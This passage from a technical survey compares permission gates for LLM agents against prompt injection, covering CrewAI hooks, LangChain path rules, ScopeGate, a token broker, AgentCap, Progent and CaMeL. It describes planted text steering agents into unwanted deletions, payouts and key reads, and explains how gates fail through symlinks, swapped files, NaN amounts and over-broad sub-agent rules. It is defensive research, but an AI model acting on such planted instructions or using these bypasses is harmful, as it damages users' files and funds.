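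The broker audit examined CrewAI 1.15.13, and CrewAI had already documented the folder limit for version 1.15.8. The two are compatible because the limit belongs to the file tool and is the same for every agent that uses it, while the audit looked for a way to give each agent only the authority its task requires.

CrewAI developers can add their own check with a hook, a function that runs before each tool call. A hook blocks the call by raising a HookAborted error. CrewAI's *Execution hooks* warns that the framework ignores any other error and continues, so that one faulty hook can't crash a run. This is dangerous for a path check, because if the operating system returns an error when the hook tries to resolve a path, the call proceeds as though the path had passed. The old Filesystem server and Cursor also allowed access when a lookup failed. A safe hook has to catch every error itself and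 raise HookAborted instead.

Deep Agents, LangChain's package for agents that work on longer tasks, includes a component that reads and writes files on disk. In June, LangChain warned that setting a root folder for this component gave no security by default. By November, LangChain's *FilesystemBackend* documentation listed a safer default mode that blocks ".." and checks that the resolved path remains inside the root folder. LangChain says this is not a sandbox and expects developers to combine it with human approval or a properly isolated environment.

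Deep Agents also has permission rules for paths, but developers must add them. The first rule that matches a call decides it, and LangChain allows any call that matches no rule. A single rule allowing /work/reports therefore restricts nothing, because a call for /work/keys matches no rule and is allowed. To limit the agent to /work/reports, the developer needs a second rule after the first that denies everything else.

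The rules do handle two problems that affected other products. With the disk component, LangChain checks both the path in the call and the location it reaches through links, and a deny rule on either one blocks the call. Request D would therefore fail if the developer had denied everything outside /work/reports. When an agent asks to delete a folder, Deep Agents checks every file and folder below it and refuses the whole deletion if a rule protects any of them. This covers the case in Leong's tests where a model could destroy a protected project by deleting its parent folder.

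But the rules apply only to the package's own file tools, not to tools that the developer writes, tools from an MCP server, or shell commands. A developer who adds the Filesystem MCP server to a Deep Agents program still depends on that server's path check.

Docker's file tools for agents have no limit by default either, because Docker treats an empty list of allowed directories as permission to use every directory.

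### When the second check disagrees with the first

LangChain also lets developers require human approval for tools they name. Since version 1.3.3, they can add a test that examines a call's arguments, for example to let an agent read a report without approval but require approval to read a file elsewhere. This authorizes calls by their arguments, although LangChain doesn't supply the test.

The test for whether a call needs approval runs once before the pause and again when the agent resumes. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* warns that if the second test finds no approval is needed, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect, even if the reviewer rejected the call. Developers must therefore write a test that always gives the same result for the same call.

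A test that looks at the disk can give a different result when it runs again after the reviewer's decision. Suppose /work/reports/latest.key links to a file outside the folder, so the call needs approval. While the reviewer is deciding, another process replaces the link with an ordinary file. The reviewer refuses, but the second test passes and the tool runs. If the process restores the link before the tool opens the path, the agent reads the file that the reviewer refused. This is request E with a much longer gap, because a person may take minutes to answer. The developer could avoid the problem by reusing the first test's result and having the tool open files with openat2.

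### ScopeGate's five decisions

ScopeGate is a gate for payment agents. It takes each call through five stages:

1. Scope: the agent must have permission to use this tool.
2. Authorization: the values in the call must match the operator's policy. For a payout, the receiving account must be in a set of verified accounts.
3. Money: the amount must be within a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: the call must carry an identifier that lets the gate recognize a repeated request, so that a retry doesn't pay twice.
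5. Default deny: the gate refuses anything that the policy hasn't allowed.

In one test, the only verified account belonged to a merchant, and the agent read planted text containing a request to pay somebody else. The agent had a payout tool, so the call passed the first stage. It failed the second because the attacker's account was not in the set of verified accounts.

| Test | Trials | Forbidden calls attempted | Forbidden calls allowed |
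|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Attacks devised by GLM-5.2 over repeated rounds | 40 | 29 | 0 |
| Two cheaper models given a false finance update | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The fixed list included altered tool names, values of the wrong type, unusual amounts and missing identifiers. In the GLM-5.2 test, nine of the other eleven calls were malformed, and the gate allowed the remaining two, which were harmless. The finance update was worded as ordinary business, and both GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini tried to make the payment every time. The payment fitted the agent's job, so little about it looked suspicious.

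The zeros show that the rules worked on the attacks tested, but those didn't include attacks on the policy itself, which the paper leaves for later work. If an agent could add an account to the verified set, planted text could make it add one and then pay that account. The set must be stored where the agent can't write, as Cursor's list of writable folders should have been.

ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but so small a sample is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26% for such calls. That rate matters because operators will probably switch off a gate that often blocks real payments.

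The prototype had an error with amounts that aren't numbers. Computers have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero, and Python's standard JSON reader accepts it as a number. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A gate therefore lets it through if the rule is

refuse if *amount* > *ceiling*.

It stops NaN if the rule is

allow only if 0 < *amount* ≤ *ceiling*.

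The two rules give the same answer for ordinary positive amounts, so normal tests wouldn't reveal the mistake. The published code rejects NaN at the money stage and includes a test for it. Leong's original freshness check had a similar weakness.

### Account numbers and folders

ScopeGate's second stage is a membership test that accepts an account if it is in the set of verified accounts. This suits account numbers because each one identifies a single account and can't contain a step that leads to another, and the payment service uses the number as it stands. If the model writes a number with an extra space, the gate refuses a payment it could have allowed, which is the safer error.

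A folder isn't a set of known values in the same way. If *S* contains only "/work/reports", request A fails the membership test because "/work/reports/march.txt" is a different string. Listing every file instead would have the same drawbacks as in Niyikiza's draft, especially for an agent that creates files.

Folders need a containment test. With *r*(*p*) as the location that path *p* reaches, the gate should accept the call when

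*r*(*p*) is inside some folder in *S*.

A developer who adapts ScopeGate for files could easily change "is equal to" to "begins with" and repeat the Filesystem server's prefix mistake. The tool also has to enforce the test as it opens the file, because *r*(*p*) depends on the disk. An account number doesn't need this step, because its meaning stays the same between the check and the payment unless the payment service reassigns it.

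The other stages are easier to apply to files. A size limit could replace the money ceiling, and an identifier for each request would help when an agent repeats a deletion after a lost reply.

### Narrower permissions for sub-agents

Frameworks often let an agent hand part of its job to a sub-agent. In Deep Agents, a sub-agent inherits its parent's path rules unless the developer gives it rules of its own. Those rules replace the parent's completely, and nothing checks that they are narrower.

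Suppose the main agent can read only /work/reports, but a developer gives its research sub-agent a rule allowing all of /work. Planted text in a report can make the main agent ask the sub-agent for the contents of a signing key elsewhere in /work, which the main agent can't open itself. The overly broad rule makes the sub-agent a confused deputy.

The broker from the second audit prevents this by handling every hand-over itself. It works roughly like this:

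1. A person grants authority for a task, and the broker issues the main agent a short-lived token with an HMAC tag.
2. The main agent asks for a token for its sub-agent and states what the sub-agent needs.
3. The broker issues a token that permits no more than the main agent's own.
4. When the sub-agent makes a call, the broker checks the token, the identity of the program presenting it, and whether the token covers the requested tool and resource.

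If *P*₀ is what the person granted, *P*₁ what the main agent may do and *P*₂ what the sub-agent may do, then

*P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀.

A macaroon's HMAC chain would let the main agent narrow the token without contacting anyone. The broker has to be running at each hand-over, but it can record every step and later withdraw the permissions it issued. In the Deep Agents example, the broker would refuse to give the sub-agent access to all of /work, because the main agent doesn't have that access.

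### What the broker's results measure

The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 direct attacks on its design. If a tag has 256 bits, a common length, the chance that any of 200,000 random guesses is correct is about 2 in 10⁷². The forgery test could have exposed a coding mistake, such as a comparison that checked only part of the tag, but it adds nothing to the existing evidence that HMAC is secure.

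Another test simulated 2,000 random hand-overs to a sub-agent under an attacker's control. With the broker, the sub-agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, where an action is a tool paired with a resource. When it received a copy of the main agent's ordinary credential instead, it could carry out all 8,100 actions in the simulated system.

The size of that gap depends on the simulation. A system with twice as many resources would give the ordinary credential 16,200 actions and leave the other number at 1.5. The paper acknowledges this and puts more emphasis on the sub-agent's reach staying the same as the system grows. That is an advantage, but it depends on someone correctly working out what each task needs, which CAPMAS sometimes got wrong in Veski and colleagues' tests.

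Counting pairs can also understate what an agent can reach. Permission to read /work/reports counts as one pair if the resource is the folder, even if the folder holds a thousand files. According to the paper, a real system must translate each tool call faithfully into a pair of tool and resource. If the software checks only the text of the path in request D, it sends the broker /work/reports instead of /work/keys, and the broker approves the call.

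Each decision on a pair took about 2.6 microseconds, not including the time a file server would need to resolve the path.

The protection against stolen tokens depends on workload identity, a way for a running program to prove which program it is. A token is useless to a thief only if the broker can tell the thief's program from the sub-agent. Separate services in a data centre can have separate identities, but agents that share a user account on a developer's computer may be able to use each other's, as with the private keys in Niyikiza's draft. An attacker who controls the sub-agent itself will pass the identity check, so they don't need to steal anything.

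The authors have a commercial interest in these results. The paper presents LLM Shield, a product of the security company VotalAI, as a working example of the same principles. The broker's code isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, whereas anyone can download ScopeGate and run its main checks with one command. LLM Shield differs from the broker because it narrows permissions through roles and attributes, and relies on the customer's identity provider to bind tokens to programs and to cancel them, so the broker's results don't show how well LLM Shield works. The authors also had not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they audited, or tested it with a live model.

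### Confused deputies inside the token's scope

The paper lists confused deputies among the threats that the broker blocks. By the paper's standard, the broker succeeds if an agent under an attacker's complete control can't exceed its delegated authority. The misuse that the broker blocked was therefore outside the token's scope. The broker would have allowed a harmful call within that scope and still met the standard.

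The claim holds for cases like Hardy's compiler, because a token derived from the user's authority wouldn't cover the billing file. Such a token removes one of Gallo's four conditions, that the deputy has a privilege the user lacks.

Request F comes out differently because of who counts as the requester. The deletion was the idea of whoever wrote the planted text, so that person is the requester. They have no right to delete april.txt, but the agent does, and the text reaches the agent as a request, which it carries out. All four conditions for a confused deputy hold. If the user were the requester, the first condition would fail, because the user may delete the file. The broker allows the call because the token covers april.txt. Leong's gate allowed such deletions for the same reason.

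ScopeGate has the same limit. In the payout tests, the money was to go to an unverified account. If planted text instead asked for a payment that nobody owed to the verified merchant, with an amount below the ceiling and a new identifier, every stage would accept it. The ceiling would at least limit the loss on each payment, just as a narrower token limits the damage to files.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other shows where each piece of content came from and where it may go. They argue that a gate should check both when the agent makes a call, because the first determines what authority is available and the second determines whether the content behind the call may use that authority. The folder /work/reports belongs in both records, because the agent may delete files there and the instruction to delete came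 from text stored there. The broker keeps only the first record, which shows that the agent may delete april.txt but not that the name came from a draft.

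## AgentCap and the origin of an argument

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that checks where the values in a tool call came from. It issues a new token for each call unless a sensitive argument came only from untrusted text. Neither the broker nor ScopeGate, the payment gate from *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), checks the origin of values.

### Seven conditions for a token

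AgentCap wraps the agent's MCP tools. A developer first writes a policy with an entry for each tool. An entry for deleting files, modelled on the paper's entry for bank payments, might contain:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Action and resource | delete, in /work/reports |
| Permitted intent | tidy_folder |
| Minimum trust score | 0.8 |
| Tool required first | list_folder |
| Lifetime and number of calls | 30 seconds, one call |
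| Sensitive argument | path |

When the model proposes a call, it also states an intent. A policy engine outside the model issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not cut the agent off for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The policy has an entry for the tool.
3. The sensitive arguments have an acceptable origin.
4. The policy permits the stated intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
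6. The agent holds valid tokens, from the same session, for every tool the policy requires first.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to both private data and outgoing email.

The engine signs the token with a private key. Before the call reaches the tool, a separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has calls left and has not expired or been revoked. The token must also belong to the agent presenting it and match the requested action and resource.

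Most of these checks do little against request F. The agent is allowed to delete files in the folder and has already listed them. The model generates the intent, so under an attacker's influence it can output any intent the policy permits. Only the third condition concerns who chose the file.

The trust score limits repeated attempts. It starts at 0.8 by default. A suspicious event, such as a refused request, multiplies the score *t* by 0.7, and a normal event raises it to *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*). Three suspicious events in a row lower the default score to 0.274, and AgentCap then revokes all the agent's tokens.

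This can also hurt the user. With a minimum score of 0.8, as in the table and in the paper's payment entry, a single refusal leaves the agent at 0.56. It then needs 79 normal events before it can delete anything again. Planted text could therefore block the user's task even if every harmful call is refused.

The token names the action and resource but not the arguments, so the wrapper must send the tool exactly what the engine checked. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes IntentFlow, a similar gate that enforces this match by hashing the approved call and comparing the hash again just before the tool runs. This detects a changed path, but not request E, where the path stays the same and the file changes.

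### The provenance rule and request F

Provenance is the origin of a value. The policy's author labels the user's instruction and selected fields in tool results as trusted, and free text from documents and other tool results as untrusted. AgentCap records the values that arrive from each. If *T* is the set of values from trusted sources and *U* the set from untrusted ones, the engine refuses a sensitive argument *v* when

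*v* ∈ *U* and *v* ∉ *T*.

Suppose the user writes "Delete draft-1.txt and draft-2.txt", and text in one of the drafts steers the model toward april.txt. That name is in *U* but not in *T*, so the engine issues no token for it. The engine still issues a token for draft-1.txt because the user named it, even if the planted text mentions it too. Leong's gate had no such rule, and planted text caused files inside the permitted folder to be deleted in 31 of 42 trials.

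In request F, however, the user asks the agent to clear out old drafts without naming any. The agent gets the names by listing the folder, so the policy's author has to decide whether to trust the listing.

| User's request | Label on the folder listing | Delete draft-1.txt | Delete april.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names draft-1.txt | untrusted | allow | deny |
| Names draft-1.txt | trusted | allow | allow |
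| "Clear out old drafts" | untrusted | deny | deny |
| "Clear out old drafts" | trusted | allow | allow |

Neither label works for the general request. The agent can't delete the drafts if the listing is untrusted, but if it is trusted, *T* includes every file in the folder, including april.txt. The listing may also be unsafe to trust, since whoever made a downloaded project chose its file names.

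Requests that leave the details to the agent are also the easiest to attack. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini without any defence. A fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document, and in 43.3% where the request specified everything.

A request can also name a file because the user wants to keep it. If the user writes "Clear out the old drafts but keep april.txt", the name is in *T* and the rule no longer protects the file. IntentFlow has the same weakness, because it accepts any text that appears in the request. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) proposes tracing a value back to the facts the model derived it from, instead of only matching its text. For april.txt, that trace should lead back to the draft.

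Paths often combine text from several sources, such as a folder from the user and a file name from a document. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a combined value the lowest trust level of any of its parts, so this path would count as untrusted. AgentCap's rule is less clear about a name in neither set, such as one the model invents for a new file. The formula allows such a name, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also describe refusing any protected argument that trusted context doesn't support.

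A value from a trusted source may not be the one the user wanted. Ameur and colleagues built 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted material, such as a company directory. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through, including ten with the wrong file path. IntentFlow blocked all 50 by comparing each value with a list of what the user had authorized. The benchmark supplied those lists, but in normal use a model must write them from the request. If the request is "clear out old drafts", a model can't list the right files until someone has looked in the folder.

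### Results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services, with attackers' instructions hidden in the data. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases.

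| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Loss on tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

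Each figure comes from a single run. On AgentDojo, the loss without an attack is about three of 97 tasks for GPT-4o and seven for GPT-5.4. The InjecAgent losses are less certain because they are based on only 51 tasks.

AgentCap alone doesn't explain why no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. The same policy guarded both models on each benchmark, so the gaps that let some attacks through with GPT-4o were also open with GPT-5.4. Newer models may also be less vulnerable to these attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo without added defences.

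Ma and colleagues tested a filter that had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but attacks that adapted to the filter succeeded 28% of the time. Rewording alone shouldn't get past AgentCap's provenance rule, but an attacker could still look for a field that nobody had labelled.

The policies also fitted the tests unusually well because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao could see the tasks in advance, whereas a developer usually can't see users' requests. They wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool and task descriptions and froze them before the runs. For InjecAgent, they used the benchmark's own record of which tool each task needs.

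### Progent's rules, written by a model

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules. Before any untrusted text arrives, the model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools and arguments. It can propose changes as the agent works. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but broader ones need approval.

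In Shi and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though their setup approved every broader rule. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo, it let through more attacks than AgentCap and completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. The researchers found that Progent often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments it hadn't predicted from the request. Its score without an attack was about 13 points below an unprotected agent's, whereas Ma and colleagues measured a loss of at most 7 points with other models. The comparison also favours AgentCap because people who had read the task descriptions wrote its policies.

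Progent could stop request F if the model narrowed the deletion rule to the drafts' names after the agent listed the folder and before it opened any of the drafts. Deleting april.txt would then need a broader rule, which the user could refuse. If the rule still covers the whole folder when the agent reads the planted text, the deletion goes through. Shi and colleagues put attacks that stay within the task's necessary permissions outside Progent's scope.

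### No real disk in either benchmark

Neither benchmark can show how a gate handles links. AgentDojo's cloud drive is an object inside a program. An agent can list, read, create, share and delete files in it, but it has no disk where a link could point elsewhere, and no other process could swap a file after it is checked and before it is opened.

InjecAgent gives the model prepared tool results and scores the calls it makes next. One attack asks the agent to move everything from a private documents folder to /tmp, but no files actually move. The example attacks in the two papers are plain requests like this one, with no ".." or links.

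A gate could therefore score 0% on both benchmarks and still fail requests B to E. AgentCap's provenance rule examines the text of a value, so it doesn't replace a path check. In request D2, /work/reports/latest.key is a link to the signing key. If the user asks for that file without knowing it's a link, its name is in *T*, and the path as written is inside the permitted folder. AgentCap would issue a token, and the tool would open the key unless it checked for links itself.

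Progent's rules also compare text, so a rule for the whole folder would allow request D. Its solver would also accept a rule for a linked subfolder as narrower than the rule for the whole folder, as the folder example in Niyikiza's draft does.

### Attacks that got through and labels written by hand

With GPT-4o, three kinds of attack still succeeded against AgentCap:

- The attacker only wanted the model to write something in its answer, so there was no tool call to refuse.
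- The attacker chose an argument that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive.
- The policy had marked the argument, but the planted value arrived through a field without a label.

In a file-writing tool, the argument for the new contents is easy to leave unmarked, because agents often have to write text based on documents. In Ameur and colleagues' main test, IntentFlow blocked every attack on a path, but all eight attacks on a file's contents succeeded. In the same way, an agent with permission to update april.txt could fill it with an attacker's text.

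Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept that AgentCap can't compensate for a source that the policy wrongly trusts. Their policy analyser finds other mistakes, such as a customer-deletion tool that no agent could use because its requirements conflicted. They suggest extending the analyser to flag missing labels.

Labels are especially awkward for files because AgentCap attaches them to the fields of a tool's output. All file contents returned by a reading tool therefore get the same label, whether the user or a stranger wrote the file. If a user asks the agent to delete the files listed in cleanup.txt, labeling file contents as untrusted blocks the task, while labeling them as trusted lets any file the agent reads supply names for deletion.

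AgentCap also doesn't yet track origins through an agent's stored memory, which is how the planted requests arrived in Leong's experiment. Automatic labelling of arguments isn't reliable enough to replace the policy's author. When Ameur and colleagues had software infer which arguments determine who or what a call reaches, it missed 25.9% of them.

### A delegated token keeps the same folder

An agent can pass part of its authority to a helper in the same session. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further hand-overs allowed. The helper's token must satisfy

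*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*.

In AgentCap, the main agent can give a helper fewer calls or less time, but not a smaller folder. If the main agent's token covers /work/reports, so does the helper's, even for a job that needs only /work/reports/2026. A macaroon would let the main agent add that limit itself, whereas AgentCap's developer must write a separate policy entry for the subfolder in advance.

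An advantage of keeping the resource fixed is that the gateway never has to check whether one folder lies inside another, a comparison that the first version of Niyikiza's draft got wrong. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a delegated token or use it in an unrelated session.

The rules compare each helper's token only with its parent token. An agent with one deletion left could therefore give two helpers a token for one deletion each, and both could use them unless the gateway counts their calls together. The checks described for a delegated token cover its signatures, limits and revocation, but not the origin of the helper's arguments. A helper might therefore be able to delete a file named only in planted text, even though the policy engine would have refused to issue a token directly to that helper.

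### CaMeL and data flow through a whole program

Debenedetti and other researchers introduced CaMeL in 2025. It separates planning from reading by using two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry out the task. The second model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

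For request F, the outcome depends on the program. One version might send each file in the folder to the second model separately and delete those it identifies as old drafts. Text planted in draft-1.txt could change the answer for that file, but it couldn't get april.txt deleted. Another version might give the second model all the files at once and have it list the names to delete. The planted text could then get april.txt added to the list. A policy could reject names that depend on the files' contents, but that would also block deletion of the real drafts.

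Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, using an orchestrating agent that gave work to specialized agents. They set no data policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, an agent copied untrusted text into its instructions for another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as trusted. An extended version of CaMeL that sends such text through a separate channel stopped all of these attacks.

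The main drawback is that the agent gets less done, because the program has to specify every step before the agent has seen any data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it was the most effective of ten defences but reduced useful work the most on four of five models.

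CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per AgentDojo task with CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence. AgentCap's checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds.
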